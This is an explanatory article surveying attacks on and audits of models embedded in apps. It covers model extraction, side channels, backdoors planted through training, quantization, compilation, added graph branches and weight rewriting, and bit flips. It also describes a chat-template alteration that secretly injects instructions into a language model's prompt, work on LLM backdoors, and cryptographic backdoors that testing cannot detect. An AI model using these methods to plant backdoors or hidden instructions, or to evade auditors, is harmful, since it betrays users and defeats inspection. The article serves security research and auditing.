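Li and colleagues tested NeuroDeX on 96 executables made from 12 models. It recovered nearly identical models from the 88 without quantization, after the correction of errors, some of which required a person to look at the code. The other eight contained quantized models, and the recovered model's top choice among 1,000 labels matched the original's 72% of the time on average. The match rate fell as low as 26.4% when the compiler had quantized the whole model with one scale, but was at least 73% when it had used a separate scale for each operation. NeuroDeX needed the original model's answers to 5,000 pictures to estimate those separate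 scales. A copy trained from scratch on the same answers matched at most 0.6% of the time.

The tests covered only image models and assumed that the researchers had the complete executable and could run it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that obfuscating the machine code could defeat parts of NeuroDeX. They also knew of no mature way to compile a language model and its weights into a single executable, so this kind of extraction matters mainly for smaller models at present.

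### Structure from power, cache and timing

Attackers who cannot read the program's memory may still be able to learn about the model by measuring effects of its computation, such as power use. Liu and Wang, whose work Huang and colleagues describe, used a power monitor to record a device's power use while it ran known, open-source models. They trained a predictor on these recordings and used it to infer the structure of an unknown model. The attack requires physical access to the device but no malicious code on it.

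A cache attack instead requires the attacker's own program to run on the same device. The cache is a small, fast memory that programs share. In one method, the attacker's program fills part of the cache, waits while the model runs, and then times how long it takes to read its own data back. A slow read means the model has displaced that data. A tool called DeepCache uses a series of these timings to infer the operations in a compiled model and their settings. Graphics processors leak similar information. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report an attack that identified models' structures from the time each operation took, with 97.2% accuracy even after the developer had disguised the operations' names.

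Knowing a model's structure helps an attacker train a copy, though the structure alone is not a working model. In one experiment, model extraction was up to 5.8 times as effective with cache measurements as without them. These measurements would be much less useful for checking what a model does, because they could show that an image filter has the structure of a ResNet but not which pictures it flags.

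### Running the model in protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) addresses the weakness of encryption by letting the app decrypt and run the model in isolated memory. But performance suffers on phones, where TEEs have little memory and limited access to the processors that make models fast. In 2020, Sun and colleagues considered it impractical to run whole models inside a TEE, partly because 54% of the apps with models used the graphics processor.

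That objection has weakened now that TZ-LLM can run an entire language model inside Arm's TrustZone, with protected access to the phone's AI processor. Huang and colleagues report that it delays the first word of an answer by 5.2% to 28.3% and slows the rest by 1.3% to 4.9%. They add that mobile platforms still lack a widely adopted system that lets ordinary developers do this without specialised work for each type of device.

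To reduce the TEE's workload, another design keeps only a small part of the model there. An ordinary processor does the heavy arithmetic with disguised weights, and the TEE converts the results back. ArrowMatch, an attack by Wang and colleagues, showed that a light disguise can fail when a developer has adapted a public language model, as many do. Adapting a model usually changes its weights only slightly, so an attacker can compare the disguised weights with the public ones.

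As a simplified example, suppose a pair of weights in the public model is (3, 4). The developer's training changes it to (3.1, 3.9), and the developer then disguises it by multiplying it by a secret number, 5, to give (15.5, 19.5). Drawn as an arrow, the disguised pair is about five times as long as the public one but points within 2 degrees of the same direction, so the attacker can match the two pairs even if the developer has shuffled them among many others. Dividing the disguised pair's length by the public pair's length gives an estimate of 4.98 for the secret number. Dividing the disguised pair by that estimate gives (3.11, 3.92), very close to the private weights. Real models use much longer lists of numbers, which makes accidental matches less likely.

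Wang and colleagues also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which randomises the directions. It adds 46% to the running time of the undisguised split, and converting the results back inside the TEE takes about 41% of the total. ArrowMatch recovers weights by comparing the exposed part with a public model, so it should not work the same way on a model trained from scratch, and it does not show that every split design is insecure.

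### Watermarks for stolen models

Watermarking helps an owner prove that someone else's model is a copy, but it does not prevent extraction. THEMIS, a 2025 tool that Huang and colleagues review, changes selected weights so that the model gives prearranged answers to certain inputs. If a competitor's model gives the same answers to those inputs, the owner has evidence of copying without seeing the competitor's file.

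On-device formats normally allow a model to run but not to be edited, so THEMIS first rebuilds it in a writable form, much as an attacker would. It watermarked the models in 327 of 403 Google Play apps (81%). When it lacked the developer's labelled data, it reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs by up to 12.76 percentage points. A thief might also hide the watermark by converting the model to another format or by having the app alter the model's inputs and outputs. An outside inspector might mistake a watermark for a backdoor, because it makes the model respond to a special input in an unexplained way.

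### Secrecy and independent inspection

Developers have a financial reason to protect their models. Sun and colleagues found that one supplier of face recognition charged between $50,000 and $200,000 a year to license its software for offline use. Users can also benefit from secrecy. One model that checks whether a live person is in front of the camera appeared in 81 apps, so a single stolen copy could help an attacker prepare fake identities for all of them.

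The same protections also obstruct independent auditors. The 602 apps with unencrypted models, which Sun and colleagues call alarming, are also the easiest to audit. Guyomard and colleagues could study SafetyCore's model directly because Google had left the file readable. They might still have captured the model from memory if Google had encrypted it, but if Google had kept it in a TEE, they might only have been able to send pictures through Google Messages and see which ones it blurred.

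Imperfect protection may hinder auditors more than thieves. A thief needs only one copy of one valuable model and can ignore its licence, so two hours of work is a small obstacle. An auditor may want to compare hundreds of apps and repeat the work whenever a model changes. At two hours per app, a survey of 1,468 apps would take nearly 3,000 hours. Auditors may also want to publish their findings under their own names, which could be legally risky if they had to bypass a licence check.

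A developer could instead give auditors the model under a confidentiality agreement. The auditors would then need to confirm that users' phones run the same model, which encryption makes harder to do from outside. Some TEE designs can prove to a remote party which software is running inside them. Developers use this proof to decide whether to trust a phone with their model, but in principle an auditor could use a similar proof to confirm which model the phone runs.

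## Changing an embedded model's behaviour

An attacker can change an embedded model when it is trained, when it is converted into a compact form for phones, when a developer packages it with an app, while it is stored on the user's device, or when an inference engine loads it into memory. Early changes usually affect the most people, because everyone who handles the model later treats the altered version as genuine.

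### Training

An attacker who controls part of the training data can give a model a backdoor that then reaches every app using the model. The usual method is to stamp a trigger, such as a small yellow square, on some of the training pictures and relabel them with the answer the attacker wants. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, express the attacker's aim as finding a model *F* that minimises

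Σ ℓ(*F*(*x*), *y*) + Σ ℓ(*F*(*x* ⊕ *t*), *c*)

Here *x* is a picture with the correct label *y*, *x* ⊕ *t* is a picture with the trigger *t* added, *c* is the attacker's chosen answer, and ℓ is a penalty for any answer other than the one listed. The first sum keeps the model accurate on ordinary pictures, and the second trains it to answer *c* whenever the trigger appears. If *c* is "harmless", an image filter trained this way blurs explicit pictures as usual but lets through those with a yellow square.

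The attacker doesn't have to work for the app's developer. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so many developers start from one that somebody else has published, which may contain a backdoor. Retraining the model on clean data often removes the backdoor. *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier experiment in which retraining prevented 94.1% of backdoor attacks. If a developer ships the published model unchanged, any backdoor stays in the app and can harm its users.

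Poisoned training data can also make a model less efficient. Many of the intermediate numbers in a neural network are zero, and some chips save time and power by skipping them. Zijian Wang and colleagues, whose work Huang and colleagues review, trained a model to produce fewer zeros. It used more energy and responded more slowly but was just as accurate, so a user might notice only that the battery drained faster. The attack may have no effect on chips that don't skip zeros.

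### Quantization

Ma and colleagues hid a backdoor in the small difference between a model and its quantized version. According to Huang and colleagues, the backdoor stays dormant in the full-precision model and activates when the developer runs the standard conversion to 8-bit integers.

The attack exploits the rounding in quantization. Suppose the image filter's weights have a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 0. A weight of 0.109 is 5.45 steps of 0.02, so the file stores 5 and the engine reads back 0.10. A weight of −0.111 is −5.55 steps, so the file stores −6 and the engine reads back −0.12. In full precision the two weights almost cancel, adding up to −0.002. After quantization they add up to −0.02, ten times as large.

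Suppose the model has 100 such pairs, and the numbers they multiply are 1 when the trigger is in the picture and 0 otherwise. For an explicit picture, the rest of the network contributes 1.5 to the total, which a sigmoid turns into a score. The app blurs any picture that scores above 0.5.

| Explicit picture | Total before the sigmoid | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger, either version | 1.5 | 0.82 | Blurred |
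| Trigger, full precision | 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 | 0.79 | Blurred |
| Trigger, quantized | 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5 | 0.38 | Shown |

Even a tester who guessed the trigger would find nothing wrong with the full-precision model. In a real attack, the weights would be less neatly arranged, and the attacker would find them by training.

Researchers later extended this kind of attack to language models. In one method, the attacker trains a harmful model, quantizes it, and works out which full-precision weights would round to the same integers. With a scale of 0.02, for example, any weight between 0.11 and 0.13 becomes 6. The attacker then retrains the full-precision model to behave well while keeping every weight inside its range. Anyone who quantizes the retrained model gets the same integers as before, and therefore the harmful model.

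GGUF, llama.cpp's file format, makes these ranges harder to calculate. Its quantization methods divide the weights into small blocks, and each block's scale can depend on all the weights in it, so changing one weight may shift the ranges of the other weights in its block. But rounding still leaves some room to adjust the weights, and researchers have demonstrated attacks on GGUF models too.

In all of these attacks, the attacker only needs to supply the original model. A developer or volunteer then quantizes it in good faith, and the quantized version harms the people who use it. Testing the quantized version might not reveal the trigger, but it would at least examine the model that people use.

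### Compilation

A compiler can also make the model that ships differ from the one the developer tested. In ImpNet, an attack published in 2022, a malicious compiler adds a backdoor while translating the model into machine code, leaving the training data and the original model clean. The attacker needs control of the compiler or the computer that runs it, and could affect every program built there.

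Research in 2025 on compilation inconsistencies showed that a compiler can change a model's behaviour even when nobody has tampered with the compiler. Compilers reorder and combine calculations to make them faster, which can change how the results round. For example, 32-bit floating-point numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so if a program adds 1 to 100,000,000, the result rounds back to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. If the program subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1.

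Compiling a real model usually changes its internal values only slightly, and most inputs give the same answer before and after. An attacker can train a model so that pictures with the trigger produce a value very close to a threshold. Rounding then puts the value on one side of the threshold in the original model and on the other side in the compiled one, and later layers turn this difference into a different answer. The attacker has to predict how the developer's compiler will round, but does not have to tamper with the compiler.

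Testing the compiled model would not close this gap for Core ML and LiteRT, because both generate some of their code on the user's device. A developer would have to run the tests on each kind of chip.

### Adding a branch to a finished model

Li and colleagues designed DeepPayload for an attacker who has an app's finished model but lacks the training data and cannot retrain it. The attack adds a second path to the model's graph of operations without changing the original weights.

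The attacker first trains a small trigger detector, a separate neural network that estimates the probability that a chosen object is in a picture. Li and colleagues used five photographs of each trigger object. They resized, distorted and brightened these, then pasted them into thousands of pictures from ImageNet, a public collection. They also pasted in unrelated objects, so that the detector would learn to recognise the trigger rather than signs of pasting. The detector processes regions of several sizes and keeps the strongest response from each, so a trigger that fills only a small part of the picture can set it off. Training took about an hour.

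The attacker next converts the victim's model file back into a graph and finds its input and output, then connects the detector to the same input through an operation that resizes the picture to 160 by 160 pixels. The original model and the detector then both process every picture.

The altered model then has to choose between the original answer and the attacker's. A program would use an "if" statement, but the graph contains only mathematical operations, so Li and colleagues built the choice out of arithmetic. If *p* is the detector's probability, the model can calculate

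*m* = sign(max(0, *p* − 0.5))

which is 1 when *p* is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The final output is

*m* × (attacker's answer) + (1 − *m*) × (original answer).

Suppose a model that tells cats from dogs gives a cat a score of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and the attacker's chosen scores are 0.01 and 0.99. If the detector returns 0.8, *m* is 1 and the output is 0.01 and 0.99, so the cat is classified as a dog. If it returns 0.2, *m* is 0 and the output is the original scores. The attacker gives the new output the old output's name, saves the graph as a model file and puts it back in the app.

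To test the detector, 30 people took 12 photographs each, indoors, outdoors and as portraits. Most of the photographs contained one of three triggers.

| Trigger | Share of triggers detected | Share of detections that were correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert icon on a phone screen | 89.3% | 97.4% | 93.5% |
| Handwritten letter T | 58.1% | 98.0% | 78.5% |
| Face mask | 73.2% | 85.7% | 81.0% |

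The 93.5% trigger rate given in the paper's abstract is the detector's overall accuracy for the most successful trigger, including photographs in which it correctly found nothing. An attacker would care more about the 89.3%, or the 58.1% for the less conspicuous letter. A missed trigger may not matter much, though, if the attacker can move the object closer and try again.

If the added path mistakes an ordinary picture for one containing the trigger, the model gives the attacker's answer to other users too. With the alert icon as the trigger, five standard image models lost 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points of accuracy on 2,000 ordinary pictures. The added path took 0.2 to 1.3 milliseconds per picture on a server's processor rather than a phone's.

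### Putting the altered model into an app

Li and colleagues searched 43,507 apps from Google Play and found 116 with models for TensorFlow or its mobile version, now called LiteRT. An automated tool unpacked each app, altered its model and repackaged it. After this, 54 of the apps (46.6%) ran without crashing, including a payment app with more than 100 million downloads. They did not test the trigger in all 54.

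An app that reads traffic signs for drivers reported a stop sign with a trigger sticker as "no stopping". Another app recognised a person holding a handwritten sign as somebody else. A third, which identifies banknotes for blind people, mistook a marked 20-euro note for 500 Hungarian forints.

In 34 of the 62 failures, the app resisted repackaging, for instance by checking at start-up that it still carried the developer's signature. In the other 28, the model was in an unfamiliar format or took inputs the tool did not support, which more engineering might overcome. Resistance to repackaging is a better obstacle, but an attacker who works on one app by hand may be able to remove the check, since it is part of the app's code.

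Li and colleagues also submitted the altered apps to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, and none of them flagged the apps. They had expected this, because most antivirus programs look for suspicious code and DeepPayload changes only the model. The result would mean more if they had also scanned apps with small code changes. Someone who can repackage an app can also rewrite its code to ignore the model's output, and that change might have passed the scan too.

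The harm falls on those who install the altered copy and, as with the traffic signs, on others around them.

### Triggers that differ from picture to picture

Anyone who compares a model altered by DeepPayload with the original will see the extra path in its graph. Wei and colleagues avoided this with BARWM, an attack that changes a model's weights but not its structure.

In BARWM, the attacker first rebuilds the app's model in a form that allows training. The original training data is not available, so the attacker collects pictures that match the model's labels. A separate neural network then hides a short string in some of the pictures by altering their pixels slightly, a technique called steganography. The attacker retrains the model to give an answer of the attacker's choice whenever the string is present, converts it back to the mobile format and replaces the original with it.

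The alteration depends on both the string and the picture, so pictures with the trigger share no fixed pattern. This defeats defences that look for one. An outsider would need both the string and the attacker's picture-altering network to produce the trigger.

Wei and colleagues collected 38,387 apps and extracted 89 models. On those whose purpose they understood well enough to attack, BARWM's success rate was on average 12.50% higher than DeepPayload's. They also measured how closely the altered pictures matched the originals, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio

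10 log₁₀(*M*² / *E*)

where *M* is the largest possible pixel value and *E* is the average squared change. BARWM scored at least 5.46 decibels higher than the other methods. At equal *M*, this means that *E* was at least 3.5 times smaller.

On four standard models, Wei and colleagues found that BARWM's accuracy on ordinary pictures was 15.69% higher than DeepPayload's. That is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding that DeepPayload reduced accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points, which left little room for improvement. The two teams probably tested DeepPayload under different conditions, so the size of BARWM's advantage is uncertain.

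BARWM also suits fewer situations. The attacker has to alter each picture digitally before the model receives it, which is easy for someone sending pictures through a messaging app. Wei and colleagues give the example of a security camera that mistakes a rifle for a mobile phone when a trigger appears in the scene. A visible object like DeepPayload's suits that attack much better than tiny pixel changes calculated for one picture.

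### Rewriting weights without training

TYPHON, an attack published in 2026, changes some of a model's weights without training it. Like the watermarking tool THEMIS, it first rebuilds the model in a writable form. It then calculates the new values and writes them in.

A simplified version of the image filter shows how changing one weight can create a backdoor. Suppose the filter's total for an explicit picture is 2 plus 0.1 times *t*, where *t* measures how strongly a certain pattern appears. The attacker changes the 0.1 to −6. In most pictures *t* is close to 0, say 0.02, and the score falls only from 0.88 to 0.87. In a picture with the pattern, *t* is 1, so the total falls to −4 and the score to 0.02.

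According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, TYPHON can either add a backdoor to a model or make it perform worse, while the model remains useful on ordinary inputs. This is not an independent assessment, because Yujin Huang, the survey's lead author, also led the work on TYPHON. But Huang and colleagues do identify a serious difficulty for the attacker, who has to find influential weights among very many that affect one another. A large model may contain no weight as convenient as the one in the example.

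*Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* describes an attack that requires knowing the model's structure but not its weights. The attacker replaces a small part of the network with a part that responds to a trigger, which can be a physical object. According to the paper, a computer virus could use this method to spread backdoors through models on users' devices. The virus would first need permission to write to those models' files.

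### Changing the code around the model

An attacker can also change a model's answers without altering its file. Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023) repackaged Android apps with malicious code in the step that prepares pictures for the model. The code altered how the app resized or rotated pictures or scaled their red, green and blue values. These changes affected the models' performance and response time.

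For example, if a model takes pixel values between 0 and 1, a white pixel should arrive as 1. If the altered code divides the usual 0-to-255 values by 510 instead of 255, the white pixel arrives as 0.5 and the model receives a darker picture. The filter may then miss pictures it used to catch. The model file's hash would still match, and a researcher who extracted the model and gave it correctly prepared pictures would get normal results.

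The attack needs the same access as DeepPayload and harms the same people. Its advantage over ignoring the model's answer is that a wrong divisor looks like an ordinary programming mistake.

### The file on the device

An attacker can sometimes replace a model without altering the app. If the app downloads its model over an unprotected connection, someone on the network could substitute another file. If the app keeps the model in storage that other apps can write to, a malicious app could find and change it. Li and colleagues describe both possibilities but did not measure how many apps they affect. Checking the model's signature every time it loads would stop either attack.

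The chat template, a short script often stored in the model file, is another weak point in language models. A language model reads a conversation as one continuous text, which the template assembles from the app's instructions and the user's messages, adding markers to separate them. An altered template could check whether a message mentions online banking and, if so, add a hidden instruction to recommend a particular website. The user would see only the original message and what seems to be an ordinary answer from the model.

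Changing the template in a model file requires no training and no change to the weights. An attacker could publish a converted model with an altered template for others to download, or use a program to edit the file on a user's computer. Comparing the weights with those of the original model would not reveal the change, but comparing the whole file would. An app that uses its own template instead of the one in the file is not affected.

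### Memory while the model runs

The last opportunity to change a model comes after the device has loaded it into memory. Repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can make charge leak from the neighbouring rows, until a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. This technique, called Rowhammer, lets a program change memory it has no permission to write to.

Flipping a single bit can do a lot of damage to a model. The weight 0.75 is stored as 1.5 × 2⁻¹ in 32-bit floating point. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes it to 1.5 × 2¹²⁷, a 39-digit number that would overwhelm every other value in the calculation. A single flip can change a weight stored as an 8-bit integer by at most 128 steps, which helps explain why earlier attacks needed 2 to 23 times as many flips to ruin a quantized model.

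In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2025), Chen, Liu and colleagues flipped bits in the machine code of compiled models instead of in the weights, and quantization did not protect the models. Models with the same structure can share the same code even if their weights differ, so an attacker can compile a similar model and search it for vulnerable bits in advance. This search raised the success rate of the chosen bits from about 2% to 70%.

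Chen and colleagues found an average of 16,599 vulnerable bits per model in the 16 compiled models they studied. In attacks on real memory chips, an average of 1.4 bit flips reduced a model's accuracy to that of random guessing, and 71.1% of the successful attacks needed only one. They say attackers could also adapt the method to force a chosen answer for particular inputs.

Chen and colleagues assume that these attacks take place on a cloud computer that runs programs for several customers, one of whom is the attacker and another the model's owner. The victims are the people who send the model their data, such as patients who submit medical images for diagnosis. On a phone, by contrast, the attacker would first have to get a program onto the device, and the study's results for DDR4 memory may not carry over to the phone's memory.

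### Which attacks could reach someone else's device

Researchers carried out all of these attacks as demonstrations. The 54 apps in the DeepPayload study were vulnerable, but Li and colleagues altered only their own copies and reported the problem to the developers. Huang and colleagues' survey describes no case of a criminal changing an embedded model on a victim's phone. This is somewhat reassuring, though a well-made backdoor is designed to go unnoticed.

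Huang and colleagues also argue that access to a model is not enough to make an attack practical. The victim's phone still has the original app, and other apps normally cannot change its private files. So the attacker has to persuade the victim to install an altered copy, and then get the trigger in front of a camera that the victim controls. On this view, the number of apps that researchers could repackage is a poor measure of how many users are in danger.

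The objection is strong against DeepPayload, BARWM, TYPHON and altered preprocessing code when the victim gets apps from an official store. It is weaker for people who install apps from elsewhere, since an attacker can offer them a repackaged copy. It is also weaker on computers, where programs running under the user's account can often edit one another's files, as with Chrome's model file on Hanff's Mac.

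An attacker who alters a model during training, quantization or compilation doesn't need access to a user's device, because the developer builds the altered model into the app, signs the package and sends it to users through the normal channels. The signature is valid because the file did come from the developer. The same is true of an altered chat template if the developer ships the file that contains it. Unless the model also misbehaves on ordinary inputs, these attacks still need an input that contains the trigger, but strangers can easily send one to a messaging filter or a browser.

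Repackaging can also be practical when the attacker owns the phone. Li and colleagues' list of vulnerable apps includes one that checks attendance, one that confirms that a patient has taken their medicine and one that lets parents control a child's phone. The person using each of these apps may want the model to give a wrong answer. They can install the altered copy themselves, which harms the employer, clinic or parent who trusts the result.

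## What inspecting a model can and cannot establish

To find out what an embedded model does, an auditor can examine its file, its answers to test inputs, the intermediate numbers it computes, and the host code. Each kind of evidence supports different conclusions.

The file shows the model's structure, which for SafetyCore pointed to an image model with four independent labels. According to Guyomard and colleagues, an output with neither a sigmoid nor a softmax usually means that the model estimates a quantity, such as an age. Some models also come with names for their outputs. These names show what the developer intended each output to mean, but the trained model may respond to something else. For example, an output named "beard" could respond mostly to shadows on the chin.

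Testing a model shows how it handles the test inputs and others like them. If an image filter misses 20 of 1,000 explicit photographs, an auditor can estimate that it misses about 2% of similar photographs. The estimate doesn't apply to drawings or photographs that contain a trigger.

Activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes, can show how it reaches an answer. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined language models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Patterns in the activations separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but these patterns did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other patterns prevented the switch, and activating some patterns produced French or German without any trigger. The researchers knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it, which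 an auditor of an unfamiliar model cannot do.

Inspecting a model does not show what the app uses it for. An app could use the same age estimate to choose a camera effect or to block a child's account. The host code shows which pictures the model receives, when it runs and where its answers go. But if the app sends the estimate to a server, an outsider cannot see what the server does with it.

### The vision models in TikTok and Instagram

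*A Picture is Worth 500 Labels* (West, Thiemt and colleagues, 2024) audited two apps whose developers had made inspection difficult. TikTok runs its vision model in its own inference engine, entirely in compiled code that the app's Java code never calls, so the tools from earlier studies could not detect it. The researchers modified Android to log function calls with their inputs and results, then searched the logs for signs of machine learning, such as lists of numbers between 0 and 1.

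Whenever TikTok's camera was on, even with no filter selected, the logs contained messages giving the number of faces, their positions, an age and a value called "boy_prob". Starting from these messages, the researchers traced the whole path from the camera through the model to an encrypted file on the phone.

The researchers tested the model without copying it. They put a phone in front of a screen in a dark room and showed it faces for two weeks while a script recorded TikTok's estimates. The faces came from FairFace, a public collection with labels for age, sex and ethnicity, and the researchers used 44,903 pictures in which TikTok found exactly one face.

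For children aged two or under, the median estimate was 13, so the model judged at least half of them to be 13 or older, old enough for a TikTok account. The medians for other young age groups were also too high, and did not fall within the correct range until around age 40. Among younger people, the age estimates were most accurate for Asian faces. The estimates of sex were least certain for Black people. The study reports medians and spreads, not the share of faces that the model got wrong, and a photograph on a screen may be harder to judge than a live face. Still, poor image quality seems unlikely to explain why the model judged so many toddlers to be teenagers.

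Instagram's model runs when a user selects a picture for a Reel (a short video), before the user posts anything. It scores the picture on 512 concepts, from facial features to landmarks, and the app keeps the ten highest scores for further processing. West and colleagues wrote a script that fed pictures to the model from inside the running app.

To check whether the concept names were accurate, the researchers matched 87 of them to labels in the ImageNet collection. Pictures that contained the named object generally scored higher than pictures that didn't. The researchers then generated faces from eight demographic groups, with and without features such as glasses, and checked most of the pictures by hand. The table shows how often the model scores a picture with the feature higher than a picture without it from the same group. Guessing would give 50%.

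| Concept | Lowest group | Highest group |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | Asian women, 78.0% | White men, 94.2% |
| Sunglasses | Indian women, 81.9% | White men, 96.4% |
| Blond | White men, 72.5% | Black women, 98.3% |
| Braiding | Indian women, 15.2% | White men, 84.3% |
| Hair | Indian women, 34.6% | Black men, 57.2% |

The first three rows show a model that works for everyone but better for some groups. The last two are harder to interpret. A result of 15.2% is far worse than guessing, so the model's "braiding" concept may not correspond to braided hair, or the generated pictures may have been unusual. An auditor who has only the concept's name can't tell which.

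The researchers also replaced the backgrounds of the generated faces with plain grey and looked for concepts that the images should not contain. "Great Wall of China" scored highest for Asian women, and "nudity" for White men.

West and colleagues did not find out what either app does with the scores. TikTok's chief executive had told the US Congress that the company would try to match users' stated ages with the videos they post, but nothing in the audit connects this model to that check. *A Glimpse Into the Pandora’s Box*, a later article by the same team, says they found no evidence of TikTok's estimates leaving the phone. This does not establish that the estimates stayed there, because both apps seemed to run fewer functions while the researchers' analysis tool was attached. TikTok's privacy policy says the company infers users' age and gender from the information it collects, which may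 include pictures. When the team looked at Instagram again after publishing the study, they found a new model with more than 1,500 concepts.

### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021 Apple planned to look for known child sexual abuse material among photos people upload to iCloud. The user's device would compute a short code, or hash, for each photo and compare it with an encrypted list of hashes of known illegal pictures. Apple called the hash function NeuralHash.

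Unlike the hash of a model file, NeuralHash is a perceptual hash, meant to give the same result for two versions of one picture. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, describe how it works. The device shrinks the picture to 360 by 360 pixels, and a neural network turns it into a list *z* of 128 numbers. The device then multiplies *z* by a fixed table of numbers *B* to get 96 sums,

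*y* = *Bz*

and records a 1 for each positive sum and a 0 for each negative one.

As a small example, suppose *z* is (2, −1) and *B* has rows (1, 1) and (1, 3). The sums are 2 − 1 = 1 and 2 − 3 = −1, so the hash is 10. If compression changes *z* to (2.1, −0.9), the sums become 1.2 and −0.6, and the hash is still 10.

On 18 August a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar announced that he had found NeuralHash in iOS 14.3, an earlier version of the iPhone's operating system, and had rebuilt it in Python. He recognised it partly because the model files had the same prefix as in Apple's documentation (AppleInsider, *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from iOS 14.3*). Early tests showed that the hash survived resizing and compression but not cropping or rotation (Schneier, 2021, *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*). The same day, another user produced a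 collision, two different pictures with the same hash.

Apple replied that this was a generic version, not the one it would use for iCloud. It also said that security researchers could verify the algorithm because it was part of the operating system. Before reporting anyone, Apple would wait until an account had 30 matches, check the pictures with a second, secret hash on its servers, and then have human reviewers look at them.

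MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) quotes two researchers who drew different conclusions. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too. Nicholas Weaver thought an attacker could do little more than annoy Apple's reviewers with junk pictures. Both can be right, since Green was talking about the model and Weaver about the system around it.

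Struppek and colleagues, who extracted the model from a Mac, soon showed how easily an attacker could force collisions. They computed hashes for 20,580 pictures of dogs to stand in for the list of illegal pictures. They then took 10,000 other pictures and adjusted the pixels of each to match the nearest hash on the list. The adjustment reduces the penalty

(1/96) Σ max(0, −*yᵢtᵢ*)

where *tᵢ* is 1 if the target hash has a 1 in position *i*, and −1 if it has a 0. The penalty falls to zero when every sum has the right sign. A second term discourages visible changes. The attack succeeded for 90.81% of the pictures, after about 1,190 adjustments on average, although some of the results had noticeable patches of colour.

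Collisions also occur naturally. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) compared 1.43 million ImageNet pictures with one another and found two pairs of different pictures with the same hash. One pair showed a nail and a ski. The article gives the rate as 2 in 2 trillion, but the 2 trillion figure counts each pair twice, so the rate is about 2 in 1 trillion.

NeuralHash does much worse on faces. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report 12 collisions among 202,599 photographs of celebrities, about 300 times as many per pair as Roboflow found. NeuralHash also gave different hashes to about two-thirds of the near-identical pictures that should have matched. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted only exact matches, and accepting close ones would catch more copies but produce more false matches. The researchers describe their natural collisions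 as the first, apparently unaware of Roboflow's. Apple told them it had reproduced all their results.

These results don't refute Apple's claim that it would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion each year, because the claim depends on the 30-match threshold and the later checks. Anyone with the model could compute the hash of any picture, but outsiders couldn't learn from inspecting it which pictures would match, because the list on the device was encrypted. A government could have used the same model to find political images by adding their hashes to the list.

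Apple withdrew the plan after heavy criticism. According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices, and Apple has not disclosed its current purpose. A new version seems to have reached Macs in early 2024, also without explanation. Researchers have had the network and its table of numbers for five years but still don't know what Apple uses them for.

### Why tests miss a rare trigger

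The TikTok audit found errors because they affected ordinary faces. An auditor who tests at random may never produce the trigger of a backdoor.

Suppose that the trigger is one particular pattern of 64 bits, hidden in a fixed place in a picture. There are 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, possible patterns. If an auditor tests a billion random ones, the chance of hitting the trigger is

10⁹ / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹

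or about 5 in 100 billion. At a million tests a second, trying every pattern would take more than 580,000 years. Testing on real photographs instead of random patterns would not help, because the attacker can choose a pattern that real photographs don't contain.

Many real backdoors don't require the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that in language models with backdoors, words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers, and the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. This gives a tester many more chances to set off the backdoor by accident. But attackers can train a model to respond more narrowly. In an attack called SHIP, the trigger is four nonsense words, and the training data includes examples that teach the model to ignore them unless all four appear in the right order.

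### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can build a backdoor into a model that no amount of practical testing will reveal. Their proof uses digital signatures, which phones also use to check who published an app. The signer uses a private key to sign any message and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check signatures but not make them.

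*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) explains the construction and applies it to image classifiers. The attacker does not change the original network but adds a signature checker beside it. The checker extracts a message and a possible signature from certain pixels of each image. If the signature is valid, the checker replaces the network's answer with the attacker's. Otherwise, the network's answer stands.

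The signature fits easily into a picture. Changing the lowest bit of a colour value alters it by 1 part in 255, which nobody would notice. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such bits, and a common type of signature needs 512.

Now suppose that a tester can submit any picture but cannot see inside the model. To notice the backdoor, the tester has to find a picture for which the altered model and the original give different answers. Any such picture contains a valid signature, and the tester doesn't have the private key, so finding one would mean forging a signature. If forgery is infeasible, detecting the backdoor this way is too. For the same reason, someone who intercepts a few of the attacker's pictures cannot use them to create new ones that trigger the backdoor.

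The proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the tester has realistic computing power and can only submit inputs and read the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor black-box undetectable if such a tester cannot detect it, and white-box undetectable if even someone with the model's structure and weights cannot efficiently distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one.

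An auditor who extracts a nudity filter can notice an attached signature checker, which no nudity filter needs. The signature construction can still escape detection by auditors who can't get the file, for instance because the developer keeps the model in a TEE. If an auditor does find a checker, it might be a watermark, because Ngo and colleagues use the same circuit to mark models and to restrict them to authorised users.

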